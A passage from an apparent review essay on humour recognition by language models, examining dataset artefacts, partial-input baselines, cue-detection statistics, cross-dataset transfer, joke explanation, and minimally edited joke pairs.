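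It is less clear how much the model depended on punctuation. The team that built the dataset had reported a score of only 75 per cent for a program using word counts, and Inácio and colleagues think this was mainly because that program discarded punctuation. But when they removed or standardised the punctuation in some early experiments with BERT, its F1 fell by only four points. If they retrained the model on the altered texts, as seems likely, the small drop means it could find many other differences between the two classes. Some of these may have been humour, and others question words or topics.

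### Where the non-jokes come from

The full stops probably became a cue because of how the dataset's makers collected texts that were not jokes. Jokes are easy to collect from websites devoted to them, but non-jokes have no equivalent source. The makers matched the satirical headlines with real news headlines. They matched the one-line jokes, many of which are riddles, with trivia questions and their answers, along with some proverbs. This was more careful than usual, and "Where is Hyde Park? In the United States." does look rather like a riddle. But the sources seem to have used full stops differently, which was enough to give the answer away.

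*Cards Against AI* (Ofer and Shahaf, 2022) describes cues that give the answer away as a common problem in humour recognition, because researchers often take their non-jokes from another domain, such as news. A classifier can then score well by learning to recognise news. Matching the jokes and non-jokes on one feature, such as whether the text is a question, removes that cue but leaves any that the researchers missed.

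People who build a dataset can avoid such cues by taking both classes from one source, but they still have to decide which texts count as jokes. Chen and Eger's serious titles came from the same conferences as their funny ones, so full stops were unlikely to distinguish the two. However, the annotators and the classifier may have tended to label titles with certain openings as funny.

### Hiding part of the input

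Partial-input baselines became popular through work on natural language inference. In this task, a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build the best-known datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and had them write a hypothesis for each of the three labels.

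In 2018, Poliak and colleagues, Gururangan and colleagues, and Tsuchiya separately reported that a classifier could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. This should not be possible, because nobody can tell whether "The man is asleep" follows from a premise without reading the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which was given only the hypotheses, had an F1 of 67.0 per cent on SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, and 53.9 on MultiNLI, which draws on several genres of text. Guessing would give about 33. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, ran the same classifier on MedNLI, a medical dataset they had built, and it scored 61.9.

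Doctors wrote the hypotheses in MedNLI, so the problem isn't limited to crowd workers who rush or know little about the subject. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021, *MedNLI Is Not Immune*) got a similar score of 62.6 with their own simple classifier, then worked out what gave the labels away. The premises come from notes on patients in intensive care, who usually have a lot wrong with them. A doctor who needs a false statement about such a patient can write that something is normal or that the patient is in good health. Of the pairs that fit this pattern, 83.8 per cent were contradictions.

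The other two labels had weaker patterns. For a true statement (entailment), the doctors often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "clindamycin" with "antibiotic", and 45.2 per cent of the pairs that fit this pattern were entailments. For a statement that might be true (neutral), they often supplied a likely cause, such as a drug overdose for a patient's confusion, and 57.8 per cent of the pairs that fit this pattern were neutral.

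These are sensible ways to write thousands of sentences quickly, and each sentence is fine by itself, but a classifier can learn from them that "normal heart rhythm" means contradiction. That rule works for patients in intensive care but would presumably fail on notes from routine check-ups, where most findings are normal.

Herlihy and Rudinger also gave their classifier the premises. Its F1 score fell from 0.63 to 0.51, so this type of classifier wasn't comparing the two sentences. They then used an automatic filter to separate out the pairs that simple classifiers kept getting right. On the difficult pairs left in the test set, the hypothesis-only score fell to 0.40, compared with 0.37 for always choosing the most common label. Part of that fall results from how the filter chose the pairs, but researchers can still use the difficult pairs as a stricter test for other models.

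A joke splits naturally into a setup and a punchline. Ofer and Shahaf split jokes this way, using data from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players fill a gap in a sentence with the funniest card. In each of nearly 300,000 rounds, a player saw one prompt and ten punchline cards and picked a winner. The losing cards came from the same deck as the winners, so this dataset avoids the usual problem of non-jokes that come from a different source than the jokes.

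The researchers trained models to predict the winning card, which a random guess would get right 10 per cent of the time. A model that saw both the prompt and the cards was right 20.4 per cent of the time, the same as a model that saw only the cards. Picking the card with the best past record, whatever the prompt, did slightly better at 20.7 per cent. A model that saw only the prompt scored 9.9 per cent, but this result is uninformative because all ten cards in a round share the same prompt, so the model could only guess.

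The models therefore seem to have learned which cards are popular and almost nothing about which card suits which prompt. Short, crude punchlines tended to win. That pattern reflects what the players found funny, so it isn't an artefact in the way a full stop is. But a card's popularity doesn't capture how it completes the prompt, which is a large part of the joke. Some combinations did much better than the card alone would predict, such as "What makes life worth living? Dying."

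Much of the model's success also came from having seen the same cards in training. When Ofer and Shahaf tested a model on cards that were not in its training data, it picked the winner 14.6 per cent of the time. They also found that telling the model the cards' order on the screen raised its score to 21.1 per cent, apparently because players favoured cards near the middle.

Language models might make better use of the prompts. The study's main models were sets of decision trees, some of which used text representations from a small pre-trained language model. The researchers did not fine-tune a language model on the game. The models also had little chance to learn about combinations from the data, since 77 per cent of the winning combinations won only once.

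### Testing one feature at a time

A word-count classifier ranks features but gives no threshold for separating cues from coincidences. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a statistical test for this in *Competency Problems*. They start from an ideal they call a competency problem, a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. If half of all texts are jokes, half of the texts containing "banker" should be jokes, and the same should hold for every other word. Getting the labels right would then require working out how the words fit together.

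The test measures how far a feature departs from this ideal:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of texts that contain the feature, p̂ is the share of those texts that have the label, and p0 is the share we would expect if the feature were uninformative. The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ under that assumption, so z is the number of standard deviations between p̂ and p0.

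For the six pun patterns together, n is 173 and p̂ is 171/173, or 0.988. With p0 = 0.5, the denominator is 0.038 and z is about 12.8. But 773 of the 1,341 test texts are puns, and using that share, 0.576, as p0 lowers z to about 11.0. Either value would be practically impossible by chance, so the difference doesn't matter here.

In a very unbalanced dataset, the choice of p0 can reverse the result. About 3.2 per cent of Chen and Eger's training titles had the label "funny". Suppose that 200 titles opened with "Don't" and 60 of those were funny. With p0 = 0.5, z would be −5.7 and the opening would look like a sign of a serious title, whereas with p0 = 0.032, z would be about 21.5. The second result is the useful one, because funny titles would be more than nine times as common among those opening with "Don't" as in the whole dataset.

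An audit usually tests thousands of words, and some will have a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, where p0 is 1/3 because there are three balanced labels. They used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With a level of 0.01, z has to be at least about 5 before a word counts as an artefact. A very large number of words were still above that threshold.

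Many of these were common words with only a slight bias. For the neutral label, the two words with the highest z were "for" and "to". A word's z rises with the number of texts it occurs in, as well as with its bias. With p0 = 0.5, a phrase found in ten texts, all of them jokes, would have a z of 3.2 and would not be significant in the corrected test. A word found in 10,000 texts, 53 per cent of them jokes, would have a z of 6 and would be significant. Earlier audits mostly ranked words by how strongly they pointed to a label, so they picked out rare words with a strong bias. The words that point most strongly to a label in MedNLI each occur in fewer than one in 200 of the examples with that label. The classifier that scored 62.6 must have combined many such cues, because no single one covers much of the data.

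Gardner and colleagues also show why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose that a phrase starts out equally common in jokes and in serious texts, but that the people who build the dataset reject a share r of the serious texts that contain it. The share of jokes among the texts with that phrase then becomes

p = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is 0.5, with r = 0.5 it is 0.67, and with r = 1 it is 1. The size of the dataset isn't in the formula, so a larger dataset built in the same way has the same bias. But z grows with the square root of n, so more of the biases become statistically detectable. The pun patterns correspond to an r of about 0.99. The collectors probably never came across many serious sentences about old bankers, which has the same effect on the data as finding them and throwing away 99 per cent.

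The harder question is whether to treat humour as a competency problem at all. Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews, which usually signals praise. A program that only has to sort reviews would do well to use the word. But people can also use it sarcastically or after a "not", so relying on it doesn't show that the program understands the review.

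This seems right for a test of understanding but too strict as a description of what a model should learn, since a formula such as "Doctor, Doctor" is legitimate evidence of a joke. The z-statistic can't distinguish that formula from a full stop, because it measures only how strongly a feature is associated with the label. Someone still has to look at the list and decide which cues are related to humour.

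### Whether the model uses the cue

These audits show which cues a dataset contains, but a model trained on it may not use all of them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) make this objection in their title, *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*. A hypothesis-only classifier sees only the hypothesis, while a model that sees both sentences may compare them even when the hypothesis alone would give the answer away.

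Gardner and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models had learned these cues by giving them single words as input. For each label in SNLI, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points depending on the label. On a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was only 2.2 points. So the models had learned some of the bias, but a one-word input is very unnatural, and they acknowledge that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

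Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a dataset can still contain such cues when a partial-input baseline fails. In a set of riddles, for example, the answer might repeat a word from the question whenever the text is a joke, and never otherwise. A classifier given only the questions or only the answers could do no better than chance. But a model given both could label every text correctly by looking for a repeated word, without understanding the jokes.

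In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) address both objections with a method that looks for cues anywhere in the input and checks whether a particular classifier uses them. They tested it on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MultiNLI. To find candidate cues, they gave a language model 5,000 sentence pairs in small batches, without the labels, and asked it for surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. They then tested which patterns tended to occur with a particular label in one part of the data, repeated the test on the rest, and kept the ten with the best overall scores.

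The next stage tested whether the classifiers were using the cues. GPT-4o rewrote sentence pairs to remove a cue without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the cue was gone, and another language model checked that the relation between the sentences had not changed. If a classifier then gave the label associated with the cue a clearly lower probability, the researchers concluded that it had been using the cue. In an audit of 100 edited pairs, 94 had kept the correct label.

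BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. The table shows four of the cues. The third column is the share of pairs containing the cue that have the label, which would be about 33 per cent for an uninformative cue. The fourth is the share of pairs with the label that contain the cue. The fifth is the change in the label's probability after the edit, in percentage points.

| Cue | Label | Pairs with the cue that have the label | Pairs with the label that have the cue | Change after edit | Used by |
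|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 39% | 88.5% | −15.0 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 53% | 31.6% | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 72% | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 83% | 1.0% | −7.4 | neither |

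The cue with the largest effect was one of the least reliable. Pairs with more than two words in common are only slightly more likely than others to be entailments, but the classifiers apparently learned this pattern because it is so frequent. This fits Gardner and colleagues' point about common words with a slight bias. A hypothesis-only baseline would also miss this cue, because word overlap depends on both sentences.

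Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the bottom row that a model doesn't always use a strong cue in its data. That is true in principle, but this cue is a weak example. It failed the test of statistical significance, probably because so few pairs contain it. Removing it still lowered the label's probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing cues that passed. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence. Both trained on the same data, but removing three of the cues that BERT used hardly affected RoBERTa.

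The researchers also retrained the classifiers to rely less on the cues. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shared words, by 12.58 points to about 65 per cent. It raised RoBERTa's by about four points from 74 per cent. These gains support the claim that the cues had been hurting accuracy, because the retraining targeted them specifically.

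The results for film reviews are more relevant to humour, because the surface words in a review are part of what its label means. The method again found ten strong cues in each of two datasets, mostly lists of words of praise or criticism. Five cues in one dataset and eight in the other appeared in enough texts to be tested, and the classifier didn't rely on any of the 13. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because people use such words to express an opinion. But the edits had to keep the opinion the same, so a rewritten review probably still contained other words of criticism. The result may only mean that the classifier didn't depend on the particular words in each list.

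In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the classifiers used all ten cues. Some cues were names of religious or ethnic groups, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. But the cue with the largest effect was a list of insults such as "idiot", which are reasonable evidence of toxicity. The method can therefore show that a classifier depends on a feature, but people still have to judge whether it should.

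The method is also limited to cues that fit into a line of code, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or general style. When several cues occur together, an edit usually removes all of them at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test humour, where some edits would be much harder to make. It is easy to remove the full stop from a Portuguese headline without changing anything else, but removing the formula from "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest" weakens the joke, even if the double meaning survives. If a classifier then became less confident that the text was humorous, it might have been relying on the formula, or it might have correctly judged that the text was less funny.

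## Training on one kind of joke and testing on another

In an audit, people can find a cue only if they think of it or recognise it in a list. A transfer test, which uses jokes from other sources, can also show that a model relies on cues nobody has noticed. For example, a model that relied on full stops will do badly on data where full stops are unrelated to humour. But accuracy may also fall because the new jokes work differently from the old ones.

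### Four datasets and two models

Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025), in *One Joke to Rule them All?*, used four datasets, each meant to represent a different type of humour:

- **Amazon:** questions that shoppers asked about products, which people had labelled as funny or not. One shopper asks whether a banana carrier will protect bananas from wolves.
- **Dad jokes:** posts from a Reddit forum, along with jokes from the same forum that GPT-4 Turbo had edited to remove the humour.
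- **Headlines:** satirical headlines from *The Onion* and real news headlines.
- **One-liners:** short jokes from the web, along with news headlines, proverbs and ordinary sentences.

The researchers cut each dataset to 6,250 texts, half of them funny, and used 5,000 for training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each. The table shows Mistral's accuracy in per cent, averaged over four training runs. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

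| Trained on | Amazon | Dad jokes | Headlines | One-liners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91 | 62 | 75 | 72 |
| Dad jokes | 69 | 94 | 68 | 71 |
| Headlines | 65 | 56 | 97 | 62 |
| One-liners | 64 | 51 | 67 | 95 |

The four in-domain results, on the diagonal, average 94.25 per cent, and the twelve transfers average about 65.2. One way to summarise this is to ask how much of the improvement over guessing carries over to a new dataset:

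share carried over = (transfer accuracy − 50) / (in-domain accuracy − 50)

Mistral averaged 44.25 points above chance in the domain it was trained on and 15.2 points above chance on the transfers, so it kept about a third of its advantage over guessing. LLaMA-2 averaged 89.5 per cent in its own domain and about 61.8 per cent on the transfers, so it kept about 30 per cent. Individual transfer scores vary widely. Each test set has about 1,125 texts, so the standard error of a single score is about 1.5 points. Mistral's 51 per cent on dad jokes after training on one-liners is therefore indistinguishable from guessing. Its 75 per cent on headlines after training on Amazon questions is far above chance.

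These figures may be slightly too high, because Turgeman and colleagues chose their training settings by the median accuracy across all the datasets, apparently including those meant to be new to the model.

Before fine-tuning, the two models scored between 40 and 56 per cent. The check used only about 125 texts per dataset, so even the 40 is not far outside the range that guessing could produce. The researchers chose these models partly for their low scores, which make the experiment easier to interpret because most of what the models could do afterwards must have come from the fine-tuning. But for the same reason, the results are a poor guide to current models, which can start with much more knowledge of humour.

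It is also unclear how much transfer to expect from one type of joke to another. Turgeman and colleagues review research on people and find that the evidence there is also mixed. Different types of joke seem to share some mechanisms, but they also draw on separate skills, and young children understand simple jokes before they understand sarcasm.

### Why dad jokes transfer mostly in one direction

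Mistral scored 68 to 71 per cent on the other datasets after training on dad jokes, but only 51 to 62 per cent on dad jokes after training on the other datasets. Turgeman and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of humour types, with dad jokes the most complex because they often combine a short story with puns, irony and cultural references. In their view, a model that has learned dad jokes can also handle simpler jokes, while headlines and one-liners are easier to recognise but teach a model less.

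Some of their own results don't fit this very well. They expected the broader datasets to be more varied, but when they measured how similar the texts within each dataset were, dad jokes and Amazon questions were the most uniform. The difficulty of dad jokes also depends on the model. LLaMA-2, trained on one dataset at a time, averaged 61.3 per cent on dad jokes, slightly more than on Amazon questions (61.0) or headlines (59.3).

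The researchers' source of non-jokes suggests another explanation, though this is an inference and they did not test it. Only the dad-joke dataset uses edited jokes as its non-jokes. GPT-4 Turbo edited them with instructions to change as little as possible, so "Why can't milk cartons walk? Because they lactose" became a question about why milk containers can't move, with the answer that they lack appendages. The result still looks like a joke. A model trained on one-liners may have learned to tell joke-like texts from news and proverbs. If so, it would label both halves of the dad-joke test as funny and score 50 per cent, which is about what Mistral scored. A recall near 1 with a precision near 0.5 would show that this had happened, but the published tables give only accuracy.

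The same explanation could account for the good transfer from dad jokes. A model can't use the riddle format to tell a joke from its edited imitation, so it has to rely on something closer to the punchline. Amazon questions are similar, because the funny and the serious ones come from the same shoppers. For Mistral, these two datasets were clearly the best to train on, with average transfers of 69.7 per cent from Amazon and 69.3 per cent from dad jokes. The two datasets whose non-jokes came from other sources averaged 61.0 per cent (headlines) and 60.7 per cent (one-liners). LLaMA-2 shows a smaller gap in the same direction.

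Shared artefacts could also have helped with some of the transfers. The unfunny examples in both the headline and one-liner datasets include real news headlines, so a model that learned to recognise news-agency style from one would have an advantage on the other. The edited dad jokes may have a different artefact, since words like "appendages" are stiffer than what people write on Reddit. A model that learned to treat stiff wording as unfunny would do fairly well on news and proverbs. The 75 per cent from Amazon to headlines is harder to explain this way, because a routine question about delivery has little in common with a news report. Mistral may have learned from the Amazon data that absurd subject matter is a sign of humour, which is at least part of the concept.

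To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the jokes and change the non-jokes. They would test each of the four types of joke against two sets of non-jokes, one of lightly edited jokes and one of serious texts from elsewhere, matched for length and format. If a model trained on one-liners still scored about 51 per cent on dad jokes when the non-jokes were trivia questions, dad jokes really would be harder. If its score rose to 80 per cent, and its accuracy on satirical headlines fell towards 50 per cent when the non-jokes were edited headlines, the difficulty would come from the non-jokes.

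### Training on several kinds at once

Turgeman and colleagues also trained the models on two or three datasets together and tested them on the ones they left out. They kept the total at 5,000 examples, so any gain came from variety, not extra data. Going from one dataset to three raised average transfer accuracy by 1.88 points for Mistral and 4.05 for LLaMA-2. Most of the gain came from the second dataset. The third added about one point for LLaMA-2 and nothing for Mistral.

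Training on three datasets instead of one produced uneven gains. LLaMA-2 improved by 8.56 points on headlines and 7.92 on Amazon questions, but lost 4.08 on dad jokes. Mistral gained 3.38 on headlines and 5.50 on one-liners, and lost slightly on Amazon questions and dad jokes. Its accuracy on Amazon questions varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so small differences there mean little.

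These gains are relative to the average single dataset, and they disappear when the comparison is with the best single dataset for each target. Mistral averaged 67.0 per cent after training on all three datasets, compared with 69.5 per cent using the best one for each target. LLaMA-2 averaged 65.75 per cent either way. Mixing datasets is still a sensible precaution, because nobody would know the best choice in advance. But the gain may come largely from including one useful dataset, so it is weak evidence that variety leads a model to a more general idea of humour.

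Although each dataset now supplied only a third as many examples, in-domain accuracy fell by just 0.49 points for Mistral and 1.76 for LLaMA-2. The models evidently needed fewer than 1,700 examples to separate the two halves of a dataset almost as well as before. That would be surprising if they had to learn a difficult concept from scratch, but less surprising if each dataset contains simple cues or if the models had already learned much of what they needed in pre-training.

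### A larger comparison with a misleading average

In *You Told Me That Joke Twice*, Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski (2023) had already run a similar experiment with more datasets and a much smaller model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on each of nine humour datasets and on a mixture, then tested every version on every dataset. Nearly all of them had an F1 above 0.9 on unseen texts from their own dataset. The exception was the version trained on a dataset made up entirely of Reddit jokes, half of them more popular than the other half, which reached only 0.70.

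Performance on other datasets ranged from excellent to very poor, even within one type of humour. A model trained on puns from the website Pun of the Day had an F1 score of 0.98 on its own test set but 0.09 on another collection of puns. A model trained on that other collection scored 0.74 on the Pun of the Day puns.

Baranov and colleagues ranked the models by their average F1 over ten test sets. The model trained on the mixture came first with 0.80. The model trained on NF, which contrasts Reddit jokes with news articles, came second with 0.74. The model trained on Unfun.me, which pairs *Onion* headlines with versions that volunteers made serious through small edits, came third with 0.73. Unfun.me has fewer than 2,000 texts, so its result looks like strong evidence for training on edited pairs.

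However, a program that calls everything funny can also score well on F1, as it would have on the two sets of real and altered puns that Zangari and Marcuzzo used. If p is the share of texts that are funny, its score is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

The program's average, calculated from the make-up of the ten datasets, would be about 0.73, the same as the Unfun.me model's. The table compares the program with the NF and Unfun.me models on seven datasets that neither model had trained on.

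| Test dataset | Share funny | F1 if everything is labelled funny | NF model | Unfun.me model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-liners | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Pun of the Day | 51% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| English puns | 71% | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Short jokes | 50% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Popular and less popular Reddit jokes | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Jokes and other texts, mostly from Twitter | 62% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
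| News headlines edited to be funny | 57% | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The NF model's scores are almost identical to those of a program that ignores the text. When Baranov and colleagues also ran their models on eight collections of other writing, including dialogue from novels and television, the NF model labelled almost all of it funny. A likely reason is length. The jokes in its training data average 27 words and the news articles average 779, so the model could have learned that any short text is a joke. That rule gives a nearly perfect score on the model's own test set.

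The Unfun.me model also labelled 78 to 100 per cent of the texts in each outside collection as funny, so its average is weak evidence that edited pairs are useful for training. The other edited dataset, news headlines that people had changed to make them funny, produced one of the worst averages, 0.35.

The mixture's lead needs a similar correction, because the mixture contained texts from several of the test datasets. On the five it did not draw on, its average F1 was 0.67, only slightly better than models trained on two of its larger parts, the mostly Twitter set (0.66) and the short jokes (0.64). All three scored below the 0.77 for labelling every text funny. F1 alone can't show whether they learned anything, because a model that labels few texts funny can be right about most of them and still score low by missing many other funny texts.

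The outside texts provide better evidence that varied training data helps. Baranov and colleagues reasoned that a good humour detector should flag more exchanges in the sitcom *Friends* than in the horror series *The Walking Dead*, and more in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* or *Three Men in a Boat* than in Dickens's *The Old Curiosity Shop*. It should also flag more figurative sentences than plain paraphrases of them. Only three of the ten fine-tuned models met all these expectations: those trained on the mixture, the mostly Twitter set and the one-liners. Even so, the mixture model flagged 51 per cent of the exchanges in *The Walking Dead*, compared with 66 per cent in *Friends*.

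More data of the same kind was less useful. A model trained on only 2,330 examples from the short-joke dataset reached an F1 of 0.90 on that dataset, and using all of the nearly 350,000 training examples raised this by three points. Among the other test sets, scores clearly improved with more data only on the one-liners. Baranov and colleagues also trained word-count classifiers for comparison, and these had a higher average F1 than RoBERTa for five of the ten training sets. The same caution about F1 applies, but this result gives little reason to think that those five RoBERTa models had learned anything beyond vocabulary.

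In another test, the researchers replaced the last noun in serious sentences with a similar-sounding word, so that a proverb about the law letting hornets go free became one about hairnets. The results were nonsense, not jokes, but the model trained on edited news headlines labelled 49 per cent of them as funny, compared with about 10 per cent for the two models trained on puns. The funny headlines in its training data were usually ordinary ones with a single word out of place, and the model seems to have learned to label any such sentence as funny, even when nothing resolves the incongruity.

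The Unfun.me results also bear on the question about dad jokes. Turgeman and colleagues found satirical headlines fairly easy to recognise when the alternative was real news. In Unfun.me the alternative is a satirical headline edited to be serious, and none of the models trained only on other datasets beat the F1 of 0.63 that comes from labelling everything funny. The model trained on English puns flagged 91 per cent of a larger set of *Onion* headlines as funny but had an F1 of only 0.61 on Unfun.me, so it must have flagged many of the serious versions too. The two studies used different models and measures, so comparing them is not the controlled experiment described above, but it suggests that lightly edited non-jokes can make a supposedly simple type of humour difficult to recognise.

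Baranov and colleagues also tested two models without fine-tuning them on humour, an early ChatGPT and the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2. Both did worse than the fine-tuned models on the datasets those models were trained on, but their results were more consistent on other datasets. ChatGPT flagged 40 per cent of the exchanges in *Friends* and 16 per cent in *The Walking Dead*, and Flan-UL2 flagged 43 and 22 per cent. Of the two, only Flan-UL2 beat the 0.63 on Unfun.me, scoring 0.69. Memorised jokes probably explain little of this, because when the researchers gave ChatGPT the openings of about 12,000 jokes, it completed at most 54 word for word. General pre-training and instruction-following therefore seem to have given these models an idea of humour that transfers better than the one RoBERTa got from fine-tuning, although they are also far larger than RoBERTa.

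### Newer tests on unfamiliar humour

Govindarajan and Biester (2025), in *Dark & Stormy*, tested the mixture model from that study on a kind of humour that its training data did not cover. They collected 1,778 sentences from the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, whose entrants try to write the worst possible opening sentence of a novel. The model gave these sentences about the same humour scores as the openings of ordinary novels, while jokes from its own test set scored very high.

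The researchers also gave the Pun of the Day model the contest's "Vile Puns", which on average scored higher than the non-puns in the model's own dataset but far lower than the puns. The model had apparently learned something that transferred to the contest puns, but not enough to recognise a pun in a long sentence with several other jokes in it. Length complicates the comparison, because the contest sentences average about 70 tokens (words or parts of words) and the Pun of the Day jokes about 14. Testing shorter contest entries, or ordinary puns placed inside longer sentences, would help to show whether the model had trouble with the humour or just with the format.

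Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, studied a related problem, predicting which of two jokes people will prefer. They used a language model, without fine-tuning it, to compare the jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. They then trained a simple regression to estimate how much each feature mattered to the people who had judged the jokes. They trained the regression separately on three sets of preferences: votes on Reddit, ratings by paid assessors, and choices by visitors to the website Humor Arena. The table shows the percentage of preferences it predicted correctly.

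| Trained on | Reddit | Paid assessors | Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83 | 52 | 51 |
| Paid assessors | 72 | 64 | 66 |
| Humor Arena | 61 | 61 | 77 |

By the same calculation as before, about 43 per cent of the improvement over guessing transferred. Transfer was incomplete even though the regression used only judgements about features connected with humour and had no direct access to punctuation or stock openings. Some of the loss must therefore come from differences between audiences, as Tikhonov and Ivanov also conclude, or from the labels themselves, since Reddit votes depend partly on how many people happened to see a joke. The whole drop in a transfer test should not be attributed to shortcuts.

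In the middle row, the regression trained on the paid assessors' ratings did better on both of the other sets than on its own test set. The assessors' preferences were probably harder to predict, so a low transfer score can result from noisy labels in the test set as well as from a poor model.

For models that write jokes, the closest equivalent is a test in *HumorGen* (2026). Its 400 prompts come in eight forms, including neutral facts, quotations and everyday situations, and none of the models had been fine-tuned on them. Two fine-tuned models with seven billion parameters ranked third and fourth out of 15, ahead of some much larger ones. So fine-tuning on humour doesn't necessarily limit a model to one form of prompt. But the jokes were judged by another language model, which might favour the same formulas as the models that wrote them, and a good rank doesn't show that the jokes were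 varied.

### When the joke depends on outside knowledge

A classifier can label a joke correctly without identifying what it is about. Explanations reveal more, and what they must cover depends on the kind of joke. Loakman and colleagues tested models on 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types, and found that no model could reliably explain jokes of all four types. Homographic puns use two meanings of a single spelling, such as "croaked", which can mean "spoke hoarsely" or "died". Heterographic puns use words that sound alike but are spelled differently. The other two types were popular Reddit jokes, one with references to particular people or events and one without.

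Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 each explained every joke. One author scored the 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and an explanation counted as good if it got at least 4 on both. Two other people also scored 320 of them, and their ratings of good or poor matched the author's about 80 per cent of the time.

A logistic regression estimated how the odds of a good explanation depended on the type of joke. Compared with heterographic puns, apparently the baseline, the odds were about 1.8 times as high for homographic puns, 0.60 times as high for Reddit jokes that needed only common sense, and 0.56 times as high for topical ones. Using the larger version of a model multiplied the odds by about 5.5, so size mattered more than the type of joke.

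The causes of the errors varied with the type of joke. With heterographic puns, models often wrongly claimed that two words sounded alike, which is understandable because they learn from spelling. Topical jokes required them to recall a fact that the text did not mention. One joke linked a detergent brand's Super Bowl advertisement to its new market in snacks for teenagers, a reference to the 2018 craze for eating laundry pods. The larger versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all recognised the reference. The smaller versions missed it, and GPT-4o Mini explained the joke by saying that teenagers are messy eaters.

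Fine-tuning on puns is very unlikely to have taught the model that fact, even if it taught a general concept of humour. A drop in performance from one kind of joke to another can therefore reflect missing knowledge, as well as a shortcut or a difference in taste. Minimal pairs avoid much of this problem because the two texts in each pair share nearly the same subject and require nearly the same background knowledge.

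## Jokes altered to remove what makes them funny

A minimal pair consists of a joke and a copy edited to remove what makes it funny. The two texts share their subject, style, length and any stock formula, so a classifier that relies on those features will give both the same label and be wrong about one of them. Researchers sometimes make several edited copies of one text, each with something different removed, and call the result a contrast set.

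A model's performance on such a test depends on two rates:

separation = share of jokes labelled as jokes − share of altered jokes labelled as jokes

Separation is the percentage of jokes that a model accepts as jokes minus the percentage of altered versions that it accepts. A perfect model has a separation of 100 points, and a model that ignores the edits has a separation of about 0, whether it calls everything a joke or nothing. A model that accepts 95 per cent of the jokes and 90 per cent of the altered versions has excellent recall but a separation of only 5 points. Researchers seldom report separation, but readers can usually calculate it from the published figures.

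Minimal pairs can have artefacts too. If the serious text is always the edited one, a model could learn to spot clumsy editing. It is also hard to remove a joke completely, so some altered texts are still a little funny.

### Satirical headlines made serious

The Unfun corpus, which Baranov and colleagues used in their transfer experiments, comes from an online game that Robert West and Eric Horvitz ran in 2019. Players changed as few words as possible in a headline from *The Onion* so that other players would mistake it for real news. For example, they could delete "Delicious" from "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species". The game works because removing a joke is much easier than writing one. *Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that *The Onion* prints fewer than 3 per cent of the headlines its writers propose.

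In *Laughing Heads*, Peyrard, Borges and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT and two related models using an extended version of the corpus with 23,113 pairs. They trained some versions to label single headlines as funny or serious, and others to pick the funny headline from a pair. The best accuracy was 78 per cent on pairs and 65 per cent on single headlines. Guessing would give 50 per cent on both tasks.

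The second task is easier for a reason that has little to do with humour. Suppose a model gives each headline a score s = t + h, where t depends on everything the two versions share and h on the words that differ. With single headlines, t varies so much from one headline to the next that it can hide the effect of h. Within a pair, t cancels out:

s₁ − s₂ = h₁ − h₂

The results for GPT-2, an older language model that had no training on humour, fit this explanation. Peyrard and colleagues picked the headline in each pair that GPT-2 gave the lower probability as the funny one, and this was right 70 per cent of the time. This method achieved nearly three-quarters of the best fine-tuned model's improvement over guessing. When they instead applied a probability threshold to single headlines, accuracy was 53 per cent.

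The lower figure of 65 per cent is better evidence that fine-tuning taught the models something about humour. Surprise alone gives a much lower score, and so does vocabulary, since a classifier that averaged the meanings of the words reached 51 per cent. BERT reached only 54 per cent when the researchers trained a classifier on top of it and left the rest of the model unchanged. However, repeated headlines may account for some of the gain. The paper describes only a random split of the pairs, so if two players edited the same headline, the original could have been in both the training and the test data.

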